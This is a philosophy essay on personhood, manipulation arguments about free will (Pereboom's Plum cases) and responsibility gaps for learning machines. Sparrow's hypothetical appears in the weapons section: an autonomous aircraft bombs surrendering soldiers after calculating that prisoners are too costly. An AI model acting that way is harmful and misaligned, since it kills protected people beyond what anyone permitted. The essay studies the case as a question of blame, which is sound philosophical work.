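Thomas Reid found a contradiction in Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On this view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy. Followers of Locke usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. That removes the contradiction but gives up the idea that people answer only for what they can remember.

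Frankfurt's 1971 account is about desires instead of memories. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. For Frankfurt, a person needs something stronger, a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He compares two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean. The other also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and thinks that all animals and very young children are wantons too.

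Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should count as the person's own just because it is about another desire. Someone might care as little about her second-order desires as the wanton does about his first-order ones, and adding third-order desires only raises the same question about them. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. But it is unclear what this commitment is if it isn't another desire.

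In a 1976 paper, *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett collected six conditions that philosophers had proposed:

1. A person is rational.
2. A person has beliefs, desires and other states that are about something.
3. Being a person depends partly on how others treat one.
4. A person can treat others in the same way in return.
5. A person can use language.
6. A person is self-conscious.

The list runs roughly from the easiest condition to the hardest. Even a chess computer is rational in a thin sense, and its opponent can treat it as having beliefs. A being needs beliefs about others' beliefs to treat them that way in return. Dennett thought language requires such beliefs, because someone who tells you something wants you to see that she wants you to believe it. He took self-consciousness to be the ability to treat oneself as one treats others in conversation, for example by asking for a reason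 and arguing against it. He thought a being must meet all six conditions to be a person, but that even this might not be enough, because "person" is partly the name of an ideal that nobody reaches.

A spider is little closer to being a person than the chess computer is. Spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders by plucking their webs, and they repeat whichever signal brings the web's owner closer. This is clever, but it requires no idea of what the prey believes, and nothing suggests that a *Portia* reviews its past or wishes it were less greedy.

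A two-year-old can talk and recognise herself in a mirror, but she has only a weak sense of herself as someone who persists over time. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues filmed children while an adult secretly put a sticker in their hair, and showed them the film a few minutes later. Most four-year-olds reached up for the sticker, but most of the younger children didn't, although many of them could say who was on the screen.

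A corporation meets surprisingly many of the conditions for being a person. It can answer for a decision made before any of its present staff joined, because its records connect it to that decision. Its board can abolish bonuses that have tempted sales staff to cheat customers, which looks like a second-order volition. It works out what other companies want, writes letters to explain itself, and reviews its own reasons. It arguably meets more of Dennett's conditions than a two-year-old does. But it fails Locke's test unless a company can be happy or miserable in some way that the people in it are not. Lawyers call companies persons for different reasons.

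### Plum and the neuroscientists

These accounts describe what a person can do and what her mind is like, but not how it came to be that way. Someone else might have arranged all of it. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris mocks compatibilism on this point. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do, and Harris says it amounts to the creed that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings". Frankfurt accepted something close to this. He held that if a manipulator gave a man a whole new character, the man would be responsible for the actions that resulted from it.

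Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, developed the worry into an argument against compatibilism. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), he agrees with Dennett that people would still shape and control their actions in important ways if determinism were true. But he thinks they would lack the control they need to deserve blame in a "basic" sense. Someone deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good.

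His argument uses four stories, in each of which a man called Plum murders a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and they know he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have killed White if they hadn't pressed it.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum's brain at the start of his life so that he would often reason egoistically and would, in these circumstances, decide to kill White. They have done nothing to him since.
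3. No neuroscientists are involved. The strict training of Plum's community gave him the same habits of reasoning before he was old enough to resist it.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing. The past and the laws of nature determined that he would become this sort of man and decide to kill White.

Pereboom wrote the stories so that Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists propose. Plum wants to kill White and is content for that desire to move him, which should satisfy Frankfurt. He responds to reasons, so in some other situations the same way of thinking would have led him to spare White. His desire isn't irresistible, and the murder is in character, since he is often selfish, although he sometimes acts on moral reasons.

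Pereboom argues from each story to the next. Plum doesn't deserve blame when the neuroscientists press the button. Acting decades earlier can't change what he deserves, so he doesn't deserve blame if they programmed him as a baby. It also can't matter whether neuroscientists or teachers shaped him, or whether anybody set out to shape him at all, so he doesn't deserve blame after an ordinary upbringing either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If determinism is true, the same holds for everyone's decisions. To resist the argument, a compatibilist has to find a relevant difference between two neighbouring stories.

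In an earlier version of the button story, the neuroscientists produced Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Kristin Demetriou objected in 2010 that this Plum wouldn't be acting at all, like the spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. In the button version, the neuroscientists press once and Plum does the rest of the reasoning himself, so it is harder to deny that he is an agent.

In Alfred Mele's 2006 version, the controller designs a man's zygote instead of tampering with his brain. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows everything about its present state and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out which zygote, if assembled now in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings that event about, and she assembles it atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he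 thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it, just as Diana planned. If the way Ernie began means he isn't responsible, and if it doesn't differ in any way that matters from an ordinary conception in the same universe, then nobody in that universe is responsible for anything. Mele is undecided about compatibilism and doesn't endorse this argument, but he thinks compatibilists need to answer it.

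### A machine that nobody made

Many people would answer that being under another agent's control makes the difference. The neuroscientists want particular things from Plum, and Diana wants particular things from Ernie, but the past is not an agent that could want anything from us.

Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”*, answers Harris's image of the puppet with a point from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, needs only to work out probabilities, but once a second agent arrives, he also has to worry about secrets and about what the other wants. Other agents may try to read our minds and influence us without our knowledge, but the rest of the world doesn't. If sunlight reflected from a ripe apple leads Dennett to reach for it, he is using information from his surroundings to control himself, and no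 puppeteer is controlling him.

Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, includes this point in a list of requirements for being open to praise and blame. A member of what he calls the Moral Agents Club is well informed, has fairly well-ordered desires, is moved by reasons, is punishable, could have done otherwise, and is not controlled by another agent. Plum fails this last requirement in the button story but meets it in the story where he has an ordinary upbringing.

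Pereboom had already tried to block this reply in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagines that the same effect on Plum's brain comes from a machine that arose by chance. Plum seems no more to blame than before, so the neuroscientists' intentions can't have been what excused him.

This is a good test because it removes the controller but keeps the cause. On the feedback account, the machine affects Plum without controlling him.

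But the result depends on when the machine acts. If it sends out a freak burst of radio waves just before Plum decides, and he suddenly reasons far more selfishly than he otherwise would have, the burst is like a seizure or the onset of a brain disease. Many compatibilists would excuse him because something interfered with his thinking and changed his decision. Suppose instead that the machine alters a newborn baby's brain. He grows up, makes friends, learns right from wrong, and at forty decides to kill for an inheritance. A random mutation could have had the same effect, and few people excuse a murderer because a mutation made him more selfish than average. Someone might excuse him anyway because he didn't choose his starting point, but that is the conclusion Pereboom is arguing for, so he can't also use it as evidence.

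The machine example therefore shows that an interruption can excuse someone even when no agent caused it. An ordinary past doesn't interrupt anything, so the example doesn't show that the past excuses everyone.

An agent who controls someone can also try again, which a chance-made machine can't. The neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time. If he had begun to relent, they could have pressed the button again, and White would have died whatever Plum thought about it. That is a reason to blame Plum less. If a machine fires only once, his second thoughts could still change what happens. But Pereboom could change the story so that the neuroscientists press the button once and go home. Then the only remaining difference from the machine case is that somebody secretly meant Plum to kill. It is hard to see why that should reduce what he deserves, since he knew nothing about it and it made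 no difference to his choice. The neuroscientists' guilt doesn't reduce his, since two people who plan a murder together can both be fully guilty of it.

Diana is more of a problem for Dennett. She seems to meet his definition of control from *Elbow Room*, because she could have produced a different outcome by choosing a different zygote. A gunman loses control of a bullet in flight because he can't foresee the wind. Diana never adjusts anything after the start, but she foresees everything, so she doesn't need feedback. Dennett comes close to admitting that such a being would matter. He writes that if he were playing rock-paper-scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing, all-powerful god, he would want determinism to be false. He adds that this unlikely situation is the only one in which he, as a responsible agent, would have any reason to worry about determinism.

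Ernie is in roughly that situation. Suppose he has a twin elsewhere in the universe who began as an ordinary zygote, is identical to him down to the last atom, and has always had the same thoughts. Dennett's list seems to imply that the twin is responsible for what he does and that Ernie isn't, or is less so. That is consistent, since one of two identical banknotes can be a forgery because of who printed it. But whether a note counts as money depends on what people have agreed, and it would be odd if what Ernie deserves depended on that too.

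Dennett mainly responds by rejecting the demand for a sharp difference between neighbouring stories. He points out that no reptile ever gave birth to a mammal, yet mammals are not reptiles. Children also become responsible gradually, and the age at which they may drive or vote is somewhat arbitrary. This is a fair point about gradual change, but Pereboom's series has only three steps. To use the comparison, Dennett has to say what increases from one story to the next. The natural candidate is freedom from other agents, but the chance-made machine was meant to show that this isn't what matters.

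Pereboom and Dennett also disagree about whether Plum could have done otherwise. Pereboom accepts that Plum has the general ability to refrain from killing, but asks whether he could have used it on this occasion. Dennett thinks this is a useless question. He judges an ability by many attempts in slightly different conditions, much as Shepherd judges a darts player's control by many throws. A golfer who misses a short putt could have holed it if he holes nine out of ten others like it. Replaying the original moment exactly would give the same miss every time, so it wouldn't show how well he putts. This is a sensible account of ability, but it doesn't answer Pereboom, who has already granted Plum the ability. He wants to know whether a man deserves to suffer for not using an ability when the past had ruled out his using it.

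In the end Dennett dismisses the question of basic desert. He says he has never seen a coherent account of it, and that an undetermined universe couldn't supply basic desert either. He wants to keep punishment because it makes social life possible, and he agrees with Pereboom that a humane system would not punish people simply to make them suffer. If so, Dennett hasn't shown that Plum can deserve blame in the basic sense, only argued that we can manage without asking whether he can.

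### Running the argument backwards

Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, calls a reply "soft-line" if it says that the agent is responsible in some manipulation stories and not in others. Michael McKenna warned compatibilists in 2008 not to rely on such replies. He thought Pereboom could usually invent manipulators who make Plum meet whatever condition compatibilists add. If they say that Plum must have the right kind of desires, for example, the neuroscientists can give him those desires. The requirement that no other agent is in control is an exception. No manipulator can make Plum meet it, so Pereboom needs the chance-made machine.

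McKenna prefers a hard-line reply, which accepts every step and runs the argument in the other direction. It starts with the Plum who had an ordinary upbringing. At the start of the debate, nobody has shown that this Plum is blameless, even if determinism is true. If there is no relevant difference between him and the Plum whose community trained him, nobody has shown that the trained Plum is blameless either. The same goes for the programmed Plum and the one in the button story. McKenna only needs it to be unclear that the button removes Plum's responsibility, so he doesn't try to prove that Plum remains responsible. He also reminds readers that this Plum isn't a robot, and that he has a childhood, friends and a conscience he sometimes listens to.

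Pereboom replied in the same year that this reasons from the evidence in the wrong direction. Someone who really doesn't know what determinism means for responsibility should look for cases that might help her decide. The button story is one, because it draws attention to a cause that we normally overlook. It would be stubborn of her to apply her uncertainty about ordinary people to a man whose thoughts neuroscientists have just altered.

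If there are no relevant differences, each side can use the steps equally well, and the outcome depends on which end of the series we are surer about. But compatibilists can reply differently to different stories. They can say that the button excuses Plum because it interrupted his own thinking, and that Ernie is responsible because nothing ever interrupted his. This reply doesn't require Ernie to differ from his twin, and it gives up Dennett's claim that the presence of another agent is what counts. Its drawback is that it makes Ernie responsible for doing exactly what a goddess created him to do.

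### What people say about manipulated agents

Pereboom reports that many people agree with him about the button story but acknowledges that some don't. Psychologists have tried to find out what people's judgements depend on.

In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw tested whether a manipulator's intentions matter when the manipulated person knows nothing about them. They recruited 78 adults in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Everyone read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, after which a group of hungry workers raided a village, stole food and killed people. In one version the government wanted the raid to happen so that it would start a war, while in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The participants then rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed.

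Average agreement was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was part of a plot. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The workers were equally hungry and had the same information in both versions.

In both versions of a second study, with 334 people, a government wanted workers to raid a village called Shaki. The workers raided Shaki in one version and a village called Nobi in the other. Participants blamed them slightly less when they raided Shaki, as the government had planned (3.89 against 4.27). Phillips and Shaw take this to show that people attend to whether the act is exactly the one planned. But the workers had heard on the news that *Shaki* had spare food, so they had a worse excuse for attacking Nobi, whatever the government intended. This could explain a difference that small.

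Their last study, which used 300 people and four different stories, is more informative. Blame was again lower when a third party had planned the wrongdoing (4.20 against 5.15). Some participants also rated whether the third party had *made* the person do it, and agreed much more when there was a plan (5.27 against 3.51). Others rated whether the *situation* had caused the act, and the plan made no significant difference to their ratings. So participants seem to have seen the same pressure as control when somebody had arranged it, rather than imagining that the plotters put people under greater pressure.

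*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments on manipulation. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He deliberately jumps up to knock over the table, and a man falls, hits his head and dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman chooses to kill the man rather than be scalded. The first experiment had 480 participants and used six such sets of stories. Answers about cause, blame, free will and moral responsibility were combined into a score from 1 to 7. Characters in the businessman's position averaged 3.52 when someone had manipulated them and 5.74 when an animal or object had prompted their action.

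That comparison changes many things at once, so the other experiments added them one at a time:

| What is added to whoever starts the chain of events | Manipulated person's rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Being human (acting by accident) | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Acting on purpose, but with no idea of the effects | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Foreseeing what the other person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
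| Intending the other person to do it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death, and causing it by changing the surroundings | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Changing the other person's desires directly | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The ratings are comparable only within a row, because the second person also acts more deliberately further down the table. In the top three rows, the starter's status had no statistically significant effect. The second person's rating fell by about half a point when the starter intended the death and changed the surroundings to bring it about, and by almost two points when the starter changed the second person's desires directly. Murray and Lombrozo call this last method "bypassing", because it avoids the person's normal way of forming desires. Bypassing seems to matter more than whether an agent is behind the act, though an agent's intentions matter too.

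None of these experiments included an animal or object that implanted a desire, which would have been the closest match to Pereboom's chance-made machine. Adam Feltz had tried something similar in 2013. According to Murray and Lombrozo, he found that a brain tumour lowered people's ratings of responsibility significantly less than deliberate manipulation by an agent did. He also gave people Pereboom's four stories and got significantly different ratings for each, although Pereboom holds that no difference between them matters.

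Gunnar Björnsson found the opposite using a story about a parasite that slowly makes a man more selfish without bypassing his ability to think and choose. Among 416 participants, the infection reduced judgements of responsibility as much as deliberate indoctrination did, provided that the story led them to see the man's behaviour as depending on the infection. This fits Pereboom's view that a manipulator only makes us notice a hidden cause that would excuse the person anyway. But readers who are led to focus on a parasite may also come to think that the man's own reasoning made no difference. Murray and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2014 that people who think determinism rules out responsibility are mostly making this mistake, because they confuse determinism with bypassing.

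These results show what people judge, not whether they are right. Most participants were Americans answering questions online for small payments, and "should be blamed" doesn't mean "basically deserves blame". If the government's secret plan makes no difference to what the workers deserve, people are wrong in at least one version of the story. They may be too lenient when there is a plotter or too harsh when there isn't, and even a perfect survey couldn't show which.

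The experiments still matter because the argument starts from our reluctance to blame Plum in the button story. If we are reluctant because the neuroscientists bypassed his normal way of forming desires, that gives us no reason to excuse people who form their desires in the normal way. If determinism is true, our reasoning has causes, but it still affects what we do.

### What Plum keeps

Even if Pereboom is right about desert, it doesn't follow that Plum isn't a person. Pereboom would still blame people, but in a sense that doesn't involve desert. On his account, to blame someone is to protest to him about something wrong he did. The aims are to protect people, repair relationships and help the wrongdoer become better. Pereboom compares locking up criminals who are too dangerous to release with quarantine. Someone who carries a deadly disease isn't responsible for the danger he poses, but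 others may confine him, as long as they do him no more harm than safety requires and try to cure him.

Quarantine works as well on a rabid dog as on a person, but a protest makes sense only if the person who hears it can understand that he did wrong and change because of it. Plum can do this in all four stories. He could find out about the button, remember what he did after the neuroscientists pressed it, and be horrified. He could wish never to be moved by such desires again and ask a surgeon to block their radio signals from his brain. He would then be thinking of himself as the same being at different times, as Locke required, and taking sides among his own desires, as Frankfurt required. But if every thought Plum had came from the neuroscientists, he could ask for the operation only if they made him ask.

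## Responsibility when no one was in control

Plum may escape blame because somebody else was controlling him. In other cases, people are harmed and nobody seems to have been in control. For example, a lift might strand its passengers after its program changes its own settings, or a company might poison a river even though every employee followed the rules. The victims want to know who is to blame, and sometimes nobody seems to be.

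On the traditional view, a person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. Aristotle recognised both conditions, since he excused people who acted under compulsion or without knowing the particular facts. A nurse who injects a patient from a bottle that somebody else mislabelled fully controls the syringe but doesn't know it contains poison. If a colleague shoves her and the needle goes into a visitor, she knows what is happening but can't prevent it.

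People can also be responsible for their lack of knowledge or control. Aristotle mentions a law that doubled the penalties for drunk offenders, because they could have stayed sober. A driver who falls asleep has no control over her car when it hits a cyclist, but she had control an hour earlier, when she noticed how tired she was and kept driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because her responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. So somebody may be responsible for an event that nobody controlled at the time.

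### Resenting and managing

Control and knowledge make someone responsible only if she is the kind of being that can be responsible. A bull, for example, may know that a walker is in its field and steer its charge accurately, but nobody thinks it is guilty.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) approaches responsibility through the feelings people have about each other. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you wouldn't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show us.

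Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", excuse a man for one injury, though we could have resented him if he had meant it. Others, such as "He's only a child", exempt him from resentment altogether, at least for a time. Strawson counts acting under post-hypnotic suggestion as an exemption, so he would probably have exempted Plum in the button story.

"Nobody was controlling him" is neither kind of plea. A schoolboy who broke a window may escape blame if older boys forced him to do it, but not by pointing out that nobody told him to. We usually have more reason to blame a person when nobody else was controlling him.

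We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward someone we have exempted. We think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. We may pity or even love him, but "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We treat machines much the same way. A passenger whose arm gets caught in a lift's doors wants someone to adjust them, but he doesn't feel insulted by the lift.

We also manage many agents without resenting them. A sheepdog, a spider and a two-year-old all act, and we train, avoid or look after them. So we can't decide whether to resent something just by finding out that it is an agent. Strawson's contrast comes much closer to separating persons from machines in the ordinary sense than to separating agents from non-agents. A person, unlike a lift, can understand a complaint and care about it. Computer programs can now apologise fluently, but an apology matters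 to Strawson only if there is goodwill behind it.

What someone feels toward a thing doesn't settle what it is. People swear at printers, and Strawson says we can look at normal adults objectively for a while, out of curiosity, as policy, or for relief from the strains of involvement. Open University notes on the lecture tentatively suggest that reactive attitudes are appropriate toward beings that can choose freely, but add that this may bring back the debate about free will that Strawson wanted to get past. Strawson's contrast between reactive and objective attitudes also doesn't depend on whether anybody made the thing, so if engineers built a machine that cared how it treated people, we might have reason to resent it.

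### Matthias's responsibility gap

People hurt by a machine usually blame its user or its maker. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will increasingly leave nobody to blame. In his example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias thinks an operating manual transfers control to the user by telling her what the device will do, and that common knowledge does the same for candles.

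His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is unjust to hold a person responsible for what a machine does unless she had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is working, in response to surroundings its maker never saw.
3. So its maker can't predict or control what it does on a particular occasion.
4. Often its operator can't either, because it is too fast or too complicated for her, or has information that she lacks.
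5. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
6. So some of the things it does are harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias largely assumes the fifth line. He adds that we won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so the responsibility gap will keep growing.

One of his examples is a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. The program that runs the lifts learns by trial and error where people are likely to be waiting. If there is a conference on the 34th floor, it learns to leave idle lifts there, and the next week it has to unlearn this. It has to try things that turn out badly in order to learn, so its errors are part of how it works. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually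 get close to the shortest possible, but can't predict what any one lift will do at a particular time.

It isn't clear that there is a gap in responsibility here. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible for this and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. He then imagines a vehicle that judges the ground by comparing it with pictures of ground it has already crossed. This vehicle also falls into a hole. If the first loss was only an accident, he needs to explain why the second leaves a gap in responsibility.

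### Weapons and the wish to punish

An example that Robert Sparrow published in 2007 is harder to dismiss. In it, a robot aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime.

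Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the aircraft itself. The programmers couldn't have predicted this attack, and they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent the aircraft out, but the aircraft chose the target. The aircraft can't be blamed, because punishing something means making it suffer, and it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that an army may kill people in war only if someone can take responsibility for their deaths, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks we have to live with learning machines.

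Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but aren't old enough to bear full responsibility. His opponents can also use the comparison, since most people blame a commander who gives rifles to children.

John Danaher argued in 2016 that there would also be a retribution gap. When someone does serious harm, people want someone guilty to suffer for it. If a robot kills a child, its manufacturer can pay the parents compensation, but that won't satisfy a wish for punishment. Danaher worried that people might then pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. His gap could exist even if Matthias's did not, because it depends on what people want, not only on who is responsible. The retribution gap might also be a reason to want punishment less.

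### Control from further away

Sven Nyholm doubts that people have lost control of these machines. In a paper published online in 2017, he argues that self-driving cars and military robots act together with the people who supervise them. Those people set the goals, can stop the machines, and change them after seeing how they perform. He compares this to an adult who robs a bank with a child's help. The adult started the robbery and is in charge, so he is responsible even if the child does most of the work.

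This agrees with the feedback account of control. Nobody can steer sixteen lifts from second to second, but a building manager can look at the waiting times each week and change the program if people on one floor wait too long. She controls how well the lifts serve the 34th floor over a month, though not where a lift is at ten past nine. If people on that floor have complained for weeks and she has done nothing, she is partly to blame for the executive's wait.

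In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon takes a related point from Richard Alterman. When a running system goes wrong, its engineers take it back, fix it and start it again, so its behaviour is partly their work even when they aren't directing it.

None of this helps with a program whose owner has died or lost the password, because nobody is supervising it any more.

### Answering for what one sets loose

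A man who lets a bull out onto a road can't control where it goes, but if it gores somebody, he can't defend himself by saying that he wasn't steering it. It is enough that he knew bulls are dangerous. Matthias accepts something like this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is probably the main one in most cases.

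He also says that statistics about how well a machine performs don't help to settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out errors. But statistics are often all that a responsible person needs. In another of his examples, a program looks for lung cancer in microscope images when no pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Suppose that a clinic tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, and the program detects all 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones. That is about 50 false alarms, so only about one positive result in six is correct. The clinic can predict roughly how many patients will get a false alarm, though not which ones. If it tells everyone who tests positive that they have cancer and doesn't offer a second test, the people who run the clinic are to blame for the distress caused by the false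 alarms.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are blameless, and for the rest we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that people may build machines that are riskier than is morally acceptable.

Sparrow could object that blaming a commander for using a risky weapon is not the same as blaming him for a massacre. Suppose two commanders send out identical aircraft after identical tests. One aircraft returns without firing, and the other bombs the prisoners. If we blame the commanders equally, the deaths make no difference to the blame, but if we blame the second one more, we blame him for bad luck. This is a real puzzle, but it isn't specific to machines. It also arises when only one of two drunk drivers hits a child, and nobody says that case leaves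 a responsibility gap.

People also give up control on purpose. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and leaves the rest to the car. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated 2026) points out that the taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action, and that it has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. The paper also warns that this autonomy reduces human control and creates new risks. A company that accepts those risks to get the benefits can't easily treat the resulting harm as mere misfortune.

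According to *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025), Champagne and Ryan Tonkens hold that a person can volunteer in advance to take the blame for what a robot will do, and Maximilian Kiener holds that a person can also volunteer afterwards. A volunteer would give the families of the dead soldiers somebody to confront. But an innocent person can volunteer, so accepting blame doesn't prove that someone deserves it.

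### Whether every harm needs someone to blame

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides writers on responsibility gaps into those who doubt the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Peter Königs belongs to the unworried group. As Champagne describes his view, anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame in the usual way, however autonomous the machine was. A gap can arise only when nobody did anything wrong, so people still have the usual reasons to be careful.

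Champagne replies that this position makes no sense. Nobody can admit that a calamity has happened and deny that it was bad, and he thinks the same is true of a responsibility gap. Blame encourages people to behave well, so it is bad when we can't assign it. Champagne says that if Matthias had written about a "responsibility problem", Königs could hardly have accepted that it existed and denied that it was a problem.

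This depends too much on how "gap" is defined. If a gap is any harm for which nobody is responsible, there is one whenever lightning kills someone, and few people think anyone should be to blame for that. A gap could instead be a harm for which someone *should* be to blame although nobody is. Gaps would then be a problem by definition, but Königs could deny that any exist.

Champagne also says that only a robot that is autonomous in a strict, "free-will-like" sense creates a responsibility gap, because nothing its makers did connects them to its decisions. Matthias's lifts aren't autonomous in this sense. They learn by a method that their makers chose, so their makers are among the causes of what they do. A robot that did fit Champagne's description would be much more like a person, and might itself deserve the blame. Champagne asks whether we would give police officers the revolver from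 the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys, if the bullets could choose where to go. We wouldn't, but if a police chief did issue such revolvers, people would know to blame the chief.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and replaces it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". There is good reason to separate questions of knowledge from questions of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to find out who was responsible when something went wrong. But someone can be responsible even if nobody can identify them, just as the Turk had an operator even when nobody could name him.

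Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for the rest of her life, even if she chose well, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt. But the hospital would still have to answer for choosing the machine and the rule it follows.

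### Whether the machine could be responsible

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that there is a gap, but he thinks our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. We can trace a harm to a machine, investigate why it happened, and correct the machine or take it out of service. But we can do all of these things to a bridge, and Strawson would call them managing the machine rather than holding it responsible.

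*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the dispute to an older one about reactive attitudes. Some philosophers think a being is responsible because our practices make it appropriate to resent or thank it. On that view, we might close a responsibility gap by changing our practices. Others think resentment is appropriate only if the being is already responsible, in which case changing our practices would hide the gap without closing it.

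Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent although nobody can properly blame it. They define an agent as a system that is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An agent that can also do good or harm is a moral agent, even if it has no beliefs or feelings. Like Abel and colleagues, they think that whether a system is an agent depends partly on how much detail the observer chooses to include when describing it.

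By these standards, Matthias's lifts are moral agents. Floridi and Sanders would call them accountable but not responsible, meaning that people may repair, disconnect or delete them but shouldn't blame them. This lets us say that the lifts did harm without pretending that anyone meant it. But "accountable" is a strange word for something that can't explain what it did, and people would repair the lifts whether or not they called them moral agents.

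Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are never moral agents. As Tollon explains her view, designers build their intentions into a system, users add theirs, and together these wholly determine what it does. A traffic light and a police officer can do the same job at a crossroads, but only the officer can act rightly or wrongly. So if a machine does harm, we should look for the people whose intentions determined what it did.

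Johnson is right about the traffic light, but "wholly determine" is too strong for a machine that learns. The designers of the lifts intended short waits, and nobody intended the executive to wait half an hour. Her view also doesn't guarantee that anyone is left to answer for a machine, since a loom still carries its designer's intentions after he has died.

Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish two senses of "autonomous", which Tollon examines. In the engineering sense, a machine is autonomous if it can operate without direct human control. In the moral sense, a being is autonomous only if it freely chooses how to act, and Johnson thinks that only humans do this. Tollon imagines that a person programs a drone to fly itself to a place that turns out to be full of civilians. The drone is autonomous in the engineering sense, but the mistake was human, and nobody would hold the drone morally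 responsible for the deaths.

Tollon criticises Johnson's moral sense of "autonomous" because it assumes a kind of free will that determinism would rule out. We would have to settle the debate over determinism before we could say whether anything was autonomous in that sense. Strawson avoids this difficulty better than Johnson. He said he didn't know what the thesis of determinism was. People don't need to know whether it is true to see that they can quarrel with an officer but not with a traffic light.

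### When a group is at fault and its members are not

Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge which option is better, and has enough control to act on that judgement. A company can make such judgements and act on them through its meetings, rules and staff.

He thinks we need to hold groups responsible because sometimes none of their members is at fault. Suppose a company opens its cable car on windy days only if the brakes, the cable and the weather are all acceptable. Three directors vote on each condition. One doubts only the brakes, another only the cable, and the third only the weather, so each condition passes by two votes to one. Every director believes the cable car should stay shut, but it opens and a cabin falls.

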